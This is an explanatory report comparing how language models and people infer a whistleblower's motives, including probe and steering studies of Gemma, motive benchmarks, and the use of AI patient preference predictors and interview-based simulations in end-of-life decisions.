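Dr Schmitt, a hospital physician, bills a health insurer for treatments she never gave. Her colleague Dr Bauer finds out. He may keep quiet, tell the hospital's compliance department, report her to the authorities or give the story to a national newspaper. Even if we know which he did, we still have to guess why. He may have done it out of a sense of duty, to protect someone, to get ahead or to ruin Dr Schmitt.

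The psychologist Franziska Brotzeller and her colleagues wrote this scenario to study what people think of whistleblowers. Each participant read one of the four endings and rated 12 statements about Dr Bauer's motives, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three statements measured each motive:

- Deontic, or duty: "Dr Bauer wanted to do the right thing."
- Prosocial, or concern for others: "Dr Bauer wanted to help others."
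- Individualistic, or self-interest: "Dr Bauer wanted to benefit themselves."
- Competitive, or the wish to harm: "Dr Bauer wanted to humiliate others."

Participants also rated him on 16 traits, such as honest, courageous and loyal, which together gave a score for moral character.

Brotzeller and colleagues recruited 125 people through a university mailing list and the website of a German popular-psychology magazine, and another 742 through a German online panel. The first group read about the fraud as a recent event on their own team, and the second group read that they had heard about it some time later.

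People thought best of Dr Bauer when he told the hospital, slightly less of him when he went to the authorities, and much less when he went to a newspaper. In the larger sample, his character scored 4.07 when he told the hospital, 2.83 when he went to the press and 2.64 when he did nothing. People also saw him as more spiteful when he went to the press, rating his wish to harm at 3.74 on average, compared with 2.13 when he told the hospital.

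### Similar verdicts, different motives

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave the scenario to five models. Each model answered 200 times for each ending and each version of the story, with persona prompts that matched the age, gender and student status of the human samples. The models broadly reproduced the human ranking of Dr Bauer's character but judged his motives differently. The table shows, for the first version of the story, how much the average ratings changed between the ending where he kept quiet and the three where he reported the fraud.

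| | People | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +0.62 | +1.12 | +2.21 | +2.27 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 | +1.74 | +4.95 | +3.62 | +3.93 |
| Concern for others | −0.01 | +0.65 | +1.74 | +2.15 | +2.60 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.31 | −1.06 | −2.76 | −0.73 | −3.07 |
| Wish to harm | +0.66 | +0.26 | −0.20 | +0.49 | −0.15 | −0.38 |

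People saw Dr Bauer as more dutiful and less selfish when he reported the fraud, but also as more hostile and no more caring. Every model treated his reporting as a sign that he cared about others. Across the whole study, the models rated his concern for others an average of 1.13 points higher than people did and his wish to harm 1.07 points lower.

People and models agreed less about his character than the correlations between their ratings suggest. These were 0.90 or higher for the first version, but Wu and Dreher warn that each rests on only four averages. Llama reached 0.92 even though it rated Dr Bauer's character almost identically whether he stayed silent (4.09) or went to the newspaper (4.08), while people rated it 0.68 points higher when he went to the newspaper. In the larger sample, the models exaggerated the difference instead. People rated his character only 0.19 points higher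 when he went to the press than when he kept quiet, while the models rated it between 0.52 and 2.25 points higher. A newspaper that used one of these models to predict readers' opinions of its source would expect them to think better of him than these participants did.

The models also seemed to give hostility less moral weight. When people rated Dr Bauer's wish to harm one point higher, they rated his character 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, with the other motives held constant. The drop was significantly smaller in every model except Gemini. This result is less secure than the difference in the motive ratings themselves, because the models used a narrow part of the scale, which makes the effect of hostility hard to measure. When Wu and Dreher repeatedly drew samples of the models' responses that were as small as the human samples, the difference was significant in over 99 per cent of draws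 for DeepSeek and gpt-oss but only 59 per cent for GPT-4o. People and models also gave all their ratings together, so we can't tell from the data whether either worked out a motive first and then based the verdict on it.

Persona prompts made little difference. A 16-year difference in the persona's age changed the motive ratings by 0.22 points at most, and usually by less than 0.10. The models' ratings also changed little depending on whether the story was first-hand or second-hand. The second human sample rated Dr Bauer's duty 0.34 points lower than the first, but the models' ratings moved by no more than 0.07 when Wu and Dreher changed both the story and the personas to match. The drop in the human ratings may have nothing to do with how people heard the story, because the second sample was also much older and included far fewer students. Every persona came from Germany, so the study doesn't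 show how the models would answer for someone from another country.

### Inside the model

A model may give low ratings for malice because it does not represent Dr Bauer as malicious. Or it may do so but not report it, perhaps because its training discouraged it from accusing people. The ratings would look the same in both cases. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tried to separate these explanations by examining the internal activity of Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google.

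As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a particular kind of information in them. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results:

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

The z's are the rescaled activations. The probe learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples, and it assigns the text to the category if the score s is above zero.

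Wu and Shi trained one probe for each motive. Their examples described 70 everyday events, such as telling a landlord or a coach about something. Each event had four versions that differed only in the sentence giving the motive, so a probe couldn't succeed by learning that certain acts go with certain motives. Three volunteers who read the texts picked the intended motive 98 per cent of the time.

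The researchers then applied the probes to Gemma at the moment when it was about to rate Dr Bauer. To compare a probe's score with the rating, they converted both to a scale based on the example texts:

index = (score − average for opposite motive) / (average for this motive − average for opposite motive)

A value of 1 matches texts that state the motive, and 0 matches texts that state its opposite. Wu and Shi treated duty as the opposite of the wish to harm, and concern for others as the opposite of self-interest. They registered in advance that they would decide between the explanations using the two endings in which Dr Bauer tells the hospital or the authorities.

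| Motive | Hospital: probe | Hospital: rating | Authorities: probe | Authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For both good motives, the ratings were well above the probe readings. Gemma even rated Dr Bauer as more dutiful than people explicitly described as acting from duty. For self-interest and the wish to harm, the ratings and probe readings were both low and close together. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma gives low ratings for malice because it represents little of it, but that it adds virtue when it answers.

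The evidence against hidden malice is stronger for self-interest than for the wish to harm. Wu and Shi re-estimated each gap 10,000 times with different selections of the 70 events. For the wish to harm, the original estimates lie at the edge of the 95 per cent intervals, which suggests that they are unstable. Gemma may also sometimes understate malice that the story makes explicit. When the story said that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the probe reading was at least 0.90 for every ending, but the rating for one ending was only 0.52.

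A probe can also miss relevant information. When Wu and Shi added that the two doctors were competing for the same position, Gemma's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50, but the probe reading rose by only 0.03. The probe evidently missed some information about the rivalry that affected the answer. Wu and Shi accept that a reading near zero means only that the probe found no signal of the kind it detects. They also note that the size of the gaps depends partly on which texts set the zero of the scale, although the overstatement of virtue appeared under all three versions they tried.

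### Changing the activations

A probe may detect information that the model never uses. Wu and Shi therefore changed the activations to see whether the ratings would follow. Like Sauter and Schirmer, they added an average difference, in this case between texts stating a motive and texts stating its opposite:

h′ = h + α(μ(motive) − μ(opposite))

Here h is the original activations, h′ the altered ones, μ an average over the example texts and α the size of the push.

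Pushing Gemma towards the wish to harm with α at 0.88 raised its average rating of that motive to the human level. This also corrected most of its underestimate of self-interest, but its rating of concern for others went from 0.53 to 0.78 points too high. Pushing Gemma away from duty hardly changed its duty rating until α reached about 0.8, after which the rating fell steeply. When the duty rating matched the human average, the rating of concern for others was 0.81 points too low.

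No single push reproduced the human ratings of all four motives. After the push towards self-interest, Gemma's average rating for that motive matched the human average, but its rating was 0.77 points too low when Dr Bauer went to the authorities and 0.45 points too high when he kept quiet. A designer who checked only the average would miss these large errors.

Wu and Shi probed only Gemma, but they also asked four newer models from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) to rate Dr Bauer. When he reported the fraud, all four rated him as more concerned for others than human raters did, by 0.59 to 1.59 points, and as less self-interested and less hostile. Outside researchers can't read these models' activations, so the similar ratings may have different causes. The results also don't show where Gemma's charitable ratings come from. Wu and Shi tested Gemma before instruction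 training too, but its ratings fell in too narrow a range for a useful comparison. One of the researchers received support from an Anthropic programme, and they state that the company had no role in the study.

### When the story supplies a grudge

A questionnaire that asks whether Dr Bauer wanted to humiliate others suggests that motive to the reader, so Wu and Shi also looked at motives that people and Gemma brought up themselves. In an earlier study, Brotzeller and colleagues had asked 201 people to explain in their own words the behaviour of Stephan, an insurance employee who learned that colleagues had given customers misleading advice. Depending on how the story ended, between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of people mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. When Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to", it mentioned such a motive at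 most 1 per cent of the time.

Some of this gap may come from how the answers were collected. Participants answered several open questions about Stephan and could list as many motives as they liked, while Wu and Shi kept only the first sentence of each of Gemma's completions. Spite is probably named more often after another motive than as the first one.

When the story mentioned that Stephan had a grudge against his colleagues, the share of completions in which Gemma gave a hostile motive rose to between 55 and 93 per cent. A sentence of similar length about Stephan moving his favourite armchair left the figure between 0 and 7 per cent, so the extra length can't explain the increase.

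The jump was largest when Stephan went to the newspaper, from 1 to 93 per cent. The percentages aren't really probabilities, but if they were, Bayes' rule would require the grudge to be about 1,300 times as likely for a malicious whistleblower as for any other. That is hard to believe, because plenty of honest employees dislike a colleague. However, readers reasonably assume that a story mentions a grudge for a reason, and nobody gave this version to people, who might also have changed their minds sharply. Still, the result suggests a risk for companies that use a model like Gemma to help assess complaints. The model might assume the best about the person who complained, then assume the worst once the accused mentions an old quarrel, which the accused has a strong incentive to do.

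### Whom silence helps

The free answers may also explain why reporting the fraud did not make Dr Bauer look more caring to people. Wu and Shi found that 53 per cent of participants mentioned concern for others when Stephan kept quiet, and 49 per cent did when he told the company's compliance department. The percentages don't show whom participants thought he was helping by keeping quiet, but his colleagues seem most likely. Gemma mentioned concern for others in 13 per cent of completions when Stephan kept quiet and 87 per cent when he told the compliance department. It gave self-interest as a motive for his silence every time.

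The statement that Dr Bauer "wanted to help others" has the same ambiguity. Readers who take "others" to mean patients will agree more if he reports the fraud, while those who take it to mean Dr Schmitt will agree more if he doesn't. People may have thought of both, but the models' ratings mostly fit the first reading. Researchers could check this by replacing "others" with "his patients" in one statement and "his colleague" in another.

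Research on whistleblowing gives loyalty a larger role than this questionnaire does. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) describe the whistleblower's dilemma as a trade-off between fairness and loyalty. In three studies with 929 participants, van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) found that loyalty doesn't always lead people to stay silent. When loyalty was on people's minds, those who thought about the dilemma abstractly were more willing to blow the whistle than those who thought about it concretely. The explanation is that abstract thinking makes people identify more with larger groups, and those who benefit from a disclosure usually belong to a larger group than those it harms. A loyal doctor might therefore protect Dr Schmitt or expose her, depending on whether he is thinking of his team or of the public.

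Loyalty is not among the four motives in the questionnaire and appears only as one of the 16 traits of good character. An observer who thinks Dr Bauer kept quiet out of loyalty has to record this as duty or as concern for others, or leave it out. A system built on these four motives would probably do a poor job of describing a workplace's expectation that colleagues protect one another.

### A German benchmark

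Both studies label their human ratings "human", but the raters were volunteers recruited in Germany, many with some interest in psychology. In the first sample, 78 per cent were women and 30 per cent were students. The data show that language models differ from these volunteers, but not whether the models would be closer to people elsewhere. In the study that Carlson and colleagues cite, Japanese participants did not infer self-interest from a gain in reputation alone, as Americans did, so some populations may well be more charitable than the German volunteers. Among the Ku Waru, who almost never attribute a particular thought to anyone in a legal dispute, many people might refuse to rate Dr Bauer's motives.

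The meaning of each ending also depends on local institutions. A German reader may wonder why Dr Bauer went to the newspaper instead of the compliance department, and suspect that he wanted to humiliate Dr Schmitt. In a country where hospitals suppress complaints and officials take bribes, going to a newspaper may be the only way to have any effect, so a reader there has less reason to infer hostility.

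People wrote about Stephan in German, but Gemma received the story in an English translation. The language of a question can change a model's answers, so researchers would need to run the models in German before attributing the whole gap to a difference between models and people.

A cross-cultural version of the study could give the scenario to people in several countries, in their own languages, and ask what they expect each institution to do with a report. Groups may use a six-point scale differently, so it would be most useful to compare how each group's ratings change from one ending to another. That would help separate differences in inferred motives from differences in moral weight.

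### Whether more suspicion would help

Wu and Shi suggest that developers could in principle correct a model that overstates virtue by calibrating its answers against human data. They think correcting a weak internal signal for malice would need a deeper change. Whether either correction is an improvement depends on what the model is for.

A researcher who uses a model in place of survey participants needs it to match the people it stands in for, including their unfair suspicions. A hospital that wants to know how staff will react to a whistleblower needs the same. In these uses, the models' overly charitable readings are errors, and calibrating the models makes sense if the data come from the right population.

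A system that judges Dr Bauer needs a different standard. He is fictional and has no true motive, so nobody can say whether the participants or the models were more accurate. People tend to overestimate self-interest, as the research on blood donors showed. If they make the same mistake about whistleblowers, a model trained to match them would copy it and harm real whistleblowers. But a system that hardly ever considers malice would fail people targeted by vindictive complaints. Wu and Shi argue that such a model is biased, because it starts from a different prior that idealizes people.

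To find out which prior is more accurate, researchers would need real cases with good evidence of the motive, such as private messages discovered later. Even these would be a skewed sample, since people who leave written evidence of spite may differ from those who don't. A hospital sometimes doesn't need to know the motive. Dr Schmitt's bills are false whether or not Dr Bauer hates her, and the hospital can check them without judging his character.

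### Choosing the list of motives

Brotzeller and colleagues chose which motives to measure partly by using participants' own words. They began with three categories from research on how people explain forgiveness and punishment: concern for others, self-interest and the wish to harm. Coders then sorted the 201 free answers and looked at what did not fit. About 31 per cent of the answers mentioned duty, so the researchers added it as a fourth motive. The same share contained something that fitted none of the four motives, so the list was incomplete even for the population that had helped to produce it.

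*MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes its categories from existing theories instead. It tests whether models can infer the motives of characters in stories told through pictures and text. In one story, a woman reaches for her phone at a formal dinner, apparently out of curiosity. Later pictures show her looking at family photographs, which suggests that she is lonely, and a good observer should revise their first inference accordingly.

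The benchmark uses a list of eight needs from an expanded version of Abraham Maslow's hierarchy: physiological needs, safety, love and belonging, esteem, cognitive needs, aesthetic needs, self-actualization and transcendence. It also uses the 16 desires proposed by Steven Reiss, which include family, honour, status, curiosity, independence and vengeance. For each of 4,023 actions in 1,000 stories, a model has to choose the right label or labels from each list and choose among explanations written for that story. An answer counts as correct only if it includes every right option and no others.

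| Task | People (% correct) | Best model (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Maslow, labels | 70.6 | 47.5 |
| Maslow, explanations | 78.6 | 52.9 |
| Reiss, labels | 60.7 | 38.3 |
| Reiss, explanations | 63.9 | 30.7 |

The eight models that Chung and colleagues tested did better on motives visible in a single scene, such as eating or romance, than on status or independence, which depend on more of a character's life. Most of the stronger models tended to name too many motives. Several of the eight were small or built for speed, so the strongest models of late 2026 might score higher.

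They also report that no model answered every question about a story correctly in more than 0.8 per cent of stories. The gaps in the table are better evidence that models lag behind people, because a perfect score on a story may be rare for people too. Each story has about 16 questions on average. If people's mistakes were independent of one another, someone who answered 68 per cent of questions correctly, the human participants' average, would get all 16 right only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

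However, "correct" here means agreement with three computer science graduate students from English-speaking universities, whom a researcher had trained to use the categories. Three other computer science graduate students produced the human scores. Their agreement shows that people with similar training can apply the labels consistently, but not whether people in other societies would explain the same behaviour with these categories. Chung and colleagues describe Maslow's levels as universal, but they chose the levels for being broad and easy to interpret, and they don't claim that either list is complete. *MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) had already used Reiss's desires to subdivide Maslow's original five levels. Reusing the categories makes benchmarks easier to compare, but it adds no evidence that the categories fit people elsewhere.

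Some of the cases in this report would fit Reiss's and Maslow's lists awkwardly. Annie, who studies because her parents expect her to, could come under family, honour or acceptance on Reiss's list, and under belonging or esteem on Maslow's. Annotators from different backgrounds might well choose differently. Dr Bauer's case is even harder to place on Maslow's list, because none of its eight needs is a wish to harm anyone. A system limited to that list would have to describe a vindictive leak as a search for esteem or safety. It would describe whistleblowers' motives even more favourably than Gemma does, and changing its prior could not correct that.

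Chung and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to infer real people's motives in high-stakes settings such as hiring, education and policing. To make a list suited to a particular community, a designer could start as Brotzeller and colleagues did, by asking people there to explain what someone did and then looking closely at the answers that fit none of the designer's categories.

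## Predicting what one person would want: patients and simulated individuals

Elena, an invented patient aged 78, has had a severe stroke and can't communicate, so her doctors can't ask what she wants or why. If her breathing fails, they will have to decide whether to put her on a ventilator, which might save her life but leave her severely disabled. She has no advance directive, a document stating what treatment a person would want. The doctors can only rely on what her family says, what she has written, and what people like her tend to choose.

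In many places, a relative decides for a patient who can't, but is supposed to set aside their own wishes. The guiding principle is substituted judgement, which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides into a question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she had been able to. The claim is that others ought to do that. When nobody can answer the question, the usual alternative is to do what is best for her.

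Relatives are often wrong about what a patient would want. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), citing a 2006 review, reports that their accuracy rarely exceeds 68 per cent, the figure that most of this literature uses. Researchers measure accuracy by asking people who can still decide for themselves what they would want in an imagined illness, then comparing the answers with their relatives' predictions. Random guessing would be right half of the time about whether a person wants a treatment, so 68 per cent isn't impressive for a close relative.

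### Predicting from people like her

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains how it would work. Researchers would survey many people about their background, health, values and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations. If a patient couldn't communicate, a statistical model would use the answers of people who resembled her in characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity, education and religion to estimate how likely she was to want a treatment.

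*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a forerunner from 2007 that relied on the preferences of the US public as a whole. Its designers acknowledged that cultural and religious groups often want different treatment at the end of life, and that they lacked the data to include these differences.

Even with those data, we can't infer a group's motives from its choices alone. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and attributes this to both cultural differences and historical mistrust. A predictor trained on this pattern would recommend resuscitation more often for Black patients. That may suit a woman who believes her faith requires her to preserve life, but it may not suit one who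 trusts her own doctor and whose neighbours refused such orders because they feared that doctors would give up on them.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) reported the first patient preference predictor built with machine learning. The study used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland, all over 50 according to TUM's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* Three models predicted whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used demographic data, the second used information hospitals are likely to have on record, and the third used richer information about the individual's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6 per cent.

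The comparison with partners is more useful than the 70.6 per cent figure alone, because the models and the partners were predicting the same people's answers. Whether 70.6 per cent is a good result depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65 per cent did, a program that predicted yes for everyone would be right 65 per cent of the time.

### Predicting from her own words

Some critics objected that a prediction from group statistics fails to respect the patient even when it is accurate, because it doesn't rest on her own values. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed further training a language model on material by or about the patient, such as her emails, social media posts, medical records, past treatment choices and questionnaire answers. Doctors could then ask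 the model what she would want in her current situation.

Nobody has yet shown that personalised patient preference prediction works. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say that they are still building their prototype and haven't formally tested it. Other researchers have run smaller tests of whether a language model can learn someone's preferences from examples. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 predicted the choices of 50 synthetic patients generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each choice was between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, side effects on health and cost. GPT-4's accuracy reached 70.5 per cent, but it was only 64 per cent when the model had seen ten of a patient's earlier answers and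 53 per cent, hardly better than guessing, when it had seen five.

Those patients also had similar preferences. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* that it is still unclear whether language models can predict choices when patients differ from one another. GPT-4 may have learned what cancer patients in general want rather than what each patient wants.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives a more direct reason for doubt. Its researchers showed language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, then asked them to predict the same person's other decisions. The examples produced little or no systematic improvement. A simple neural network fitted to the same 20 examples correctly predicted about 82 per cent of the decisions, so the language models failed to use information that the examples contained. But the language models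 saw the examples only in their prompts, and a model trained further on a person's choices might do better.

None of these predictors has gone beyond testing. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* describes models that a researcher named Ahmad is developing at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, to predict patients' preferences from their injuries, medical history, earlier treatment choices and demographic information. He hopes the models will be right about two-thirds of the time. No patient had used them when the article was published. Ahmad can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can later say whether it was right. Patients who would have refused treatment and died can't correct the model, and survivors may be happier with their treatment than they had expected.

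### Simulating a thousand Americans

Research outside medicine gives a better idea of how much a person's own account adds to a demographic description. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 adults in the United States. An AI interviewer questioned each of them for about two hours about their life story and their views on current issues, and based its follow-up questions on their answers. Participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality test. They also played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

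In the current version of the study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 information about one participant at a time and told it to answer as that person. They removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, so that the model couldn't copy an answer. The table shows how often its answers to 150 core survey questions matched the participant's. The last column divides each figure by 79.5 per cent, how often participants gave the same answer two weeks later.

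| Source of the prediction | Answers matched (%) | Relative to participants' own consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3 | 75 |
| Demographics | 60.4 | 76 |
| Short self-description | 59.7 | 75 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 87 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3 | 87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8 | 92 |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5 | 100 |

Dividing by people's own consistency makes sense, since a simulation can't be expected to match someone's answers much better than she does herself. But the result is easy to misread as the percentage of answers the simulation got right. An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure was normalized in the same way, and compares it with about 70 per cent for demographics alone. On this scale, a program that gives everyone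 the same answers scores 75 per cent.

Earp and colleagues explain the normalization too, but then say that a medical predictor with "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most relatives. The relatives' 68 per cent is a raw figure, and if people repeat 79.5 per cent of their answers, a normalized 85 per cent is also a raw accuracy of about 68 per cent. Even the raw figures aren't really comparable, because many survey questions offer more than two answers and random guessing would match only 35 per cent of people's answers. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a simulation would predict better than Elena's daughters.

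The interviews did improve predictions. Predictions based on demographics were barely more accurate than those that ignored all differences between people, while predictions based on interviews closed almost half of the gap between demographics and participants' own consistency. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

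Those inferred answers bear on a dilemma in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026). If Elena wrote plainly in her emails that she would refuse a ventilator, her doctors can read them without a predictor, and if she wrote nothing relevant, a predictor may have no basis for a prediction. The interviews suggest that much of what people say falls between these cases. But inferences about ventilators may not be as reliable as inferences about supervisors.

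The interviews didn't improve predictions of how participants played economic games, such as deciding how much money to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.28 with the interview. Predicting the average choice for everyone would also have given an error of 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. This is a concern for designers who want to predict real treatment decisions, since the best results came from predicting answers to questionnaires.

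The study also covers only Americans, and only in English. Three of its researchers have since founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

### From description to stereotype

A demographic prompt can make a simulation less like the person it represents. Park and colleagues compared each simulation with a generic one that had no information about anybody. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the generic one 75 per cent of the time and with the person only 61 per cent of the time. Simulations based on the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic one 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent. The demographic result fits the whistleblower study, where changing the persona barely changed the models' ratings.

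Demographic prompts also made the simulated people too alike. Their answers had only 70 per cent of the real spread and followed political ideology much too closely. The average correlation between a participant's attitudes and ideology was 0.26 in reality and 0.57 in the simulations. Simulated conservatives, for example, seldom held the few liberal opinions that real conservatives often hold. Interviews and surveys reduced this stereotyping but did not remove it, raising the spread to 87 per cent of its true size and lowering the correlation to 0.38.

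A short personal description didn't solve the problem either. Simulations based on a paragraph that participants wrote about themselves agreed more with a prediction from age, gender, race and politics than with the participants, by 15.6 percentage points. If Elena had described herself as a Catholic grandmother who loves her garden, the simulation might have reflected mainly that she was Catholic and a grandmother. Simulations based on both interviews and surveys agreed more with the real person than with the demographic prediction, but only by 3.6 points.

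Giving the simulations more information narrowed the gap in accuracy between political groups from 7.9 points to 5.2, but widened the gap between people who attend religious services more and less often from 2.7 to 3.9. That increase is small, but religion is one of the strongest influences on what people want at the end of life.

### Choices and the reasons for them

Starke and his colleague Ralf Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss predictor, had argued that a personalized predictor can't respect a patient's autonomy because it doesn't understand her reasons. In their view, relatives can sometimes understand them because they have shared her life. Earp and colleagues reply that the predictor only has to predict the patient's choice. If we know that Grandpa wouldn't want treatment in a coma with little chance of recovery, they say, we can respect his wishes without knowing exactly why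 he has them. They add that relatives who often predict a patient's choice wrongly probably don't understand her reasons very well either.

They also point out that a language model can give reasons that people can check. In their example, it might cite an email in which John told Jack how sad he was that Jack's father could no longer communicate after a stroke, and that he would never want to live like that. The family could then read the email themselves. But a model may give a plausible reason that it didn't use to make its prediction.

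Later in the same article, Earp and colleagues make a concession that makes the reply about Grandpa harder to maintain. They agree with another critic, Schwan, that the predictor should aim at the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, not the one she would actually choose, because fear or weakness of will might influence her choice. A patient who always refused injections because of a morbid fear of needles should still get medicine through a drip. But to make that exception, someone has to know that she refused out of fear. Another patient might refuse the same drip because she thinks she has lived long enough, and the predictor would have to treat the two differently.

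The usual tests can't show whether a model distinguishes refusals that patients endorse from those they don't. They count a prediction as correct if it matches what a patient says she would choose, even if she would refuse out of fear. Researchers could also ask participants why they would refuse and whether they would want doctors to respect that reason, then test whether the model picks out the refusals that participants endorse.

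Reasons also matter when circumstances change. Suppose Elena once refused an operation because she didn't want her daughters to pay for it. If her insurance now covers the ventilator, her earlier refusal is poor evidence of whether she would want it. A model that has learned only that she turns down expensive treatment would get this wrong.

### Old words and other people's secrets

A person's records may also describe who she used to be. Critics of the personalized predictor say that patients are poor judges of what they will want later, and that illness, faith or love can change people in ways their past writing doesn't indicate. Another problem is that people write social media posts for an audience. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives rely on old memories too, that an advance directive may be many years old, and that a predictor could include what someone wrote last month. People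 may also present themselves as more devout or devoted than they are when they discuss a directive in front of their family.

This shows that the alternatives to the predictor have the same weakness, but it doesn't settle how much weight old evidence should get. A model needs some assumption about how fast preferences change. Participants in the interview study changed about a fifth of their survey answers in just two weeks, though some of those changes were probably due to carelessness and not a change of mind. If Elena wrote about ventilators 15 years ago, a designer has to decide whether to treat this as her settled view or as how she felt at the time.

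The best evidence of what someone would want is often private. Earp and colleagues propose that people decide in advance which records a predictor may use. If someone hasn't decided, a relative could consent for her, or the model could use only public material. They also suggest running the model on the hospital's own computers, so the records don't have to go to an outside company.

These measures would protect the patient better than they protect her correspondents. The email about Jack's father contains details of his illness, and John's consent doesn't cover them. Using local computers wouldn't keep secrets from the family either. A daughter who asks for the evidence behind a prediction might read what her mother wrote to a friend about her.

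A predictor may need less private material than its supporters assume. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80 per cent of each interview, the simulations matched 67.1 per cent of survey answers, compared with 69.4 per cent when they used the whole interview. The shortened interviews kept about three quarters of the improvement over predictions from demographics. Bullet-point summaries did almost as well as full transcripts. Both analyses were exploratory, and the few minutes in which someone describes a parent's death might matter far more for a decision about a ventilator than for a survey about politics. But a short interview relevant to the treatment decision, with the patient's consent, seems a better place to start than all of her email.

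### When the patient wants her family to decide

Some patients may not want anyone to predict their individual preferences. A woman with an interdependent model of agency, for example, may think her family should decide whether she goes on a ventilator. Using a predictor to search her emails for her own opinion about ventilators would treat the decision as hers alone, which she never intended.

Elena's case can show how far the answers may differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 per cent of people of her age, religion and background would accept a ventilator. A group predictor would recommend one. But Elena's husband spent his last month on a ventilator, and afterwards she told several friends by email that she would never want that herself. Suppose that 40 per cent of the people in her group who would refuse a ventilator would have written something like this, compared with 5 per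 cent of those who would accept one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she would accept is

(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.035 / 0.155

or about 0.23. The personalized predictor would recommend against the ventilator.

But last year Elena told her doctor that if anything happened to her, her two daughters should decide. The daughters have read the emails and want to try the ventilator for two weeks, then stop if she doesn't improve.

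| Evidence | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Group data | Use the ventilator |
| Group data and her emails | Don't use the ventilator |
| Her wish that her daughters decide | Use it for two weeks, then decide again |

Her group still matters once the emails are taken into account. If 90 per cent of her group would accept a ventilator, the same emails would leave the probability at 0.045 / 0.085, or about 0.53, and the predictor would narrowly recommend using it. So two women who wrote identical emails could get opposite recommendations because they belong to different religions. In a language model, the starting assumption comes from the original training and is not visible. Starke and Jox warned that such a model might fall back on the most common view in its training data, and Earp and colleagues accept that the strength of this effect depends on technical choices in the further training.

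Neither calculation includes the possibility that Elena would hand over the decision. If a program can only recommend for or against a treatment, "ask my daughters" has a probability of zero, as does any motive its designer leaves out. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that predictors in non-Western countries would need linguistic and cultural adaptation, but a model that worked perfectly in Chinese would still miss this answer if nobody had included it. Designers could add a separate question about who should decide, and ask it before any question about treatment. Substituted judgement seems to require this, because if Elena could speak, she might well ask her daughters to decide.

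Families may claim more authority than the patient gave them. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one supported using a patient preference predictor, and the other five said they wouldn't use one because they decided by the patient's best interests. A common view was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. The interviews don't show that patients share this view, and the article mentions earlier research in which patients strongly supported predictors.

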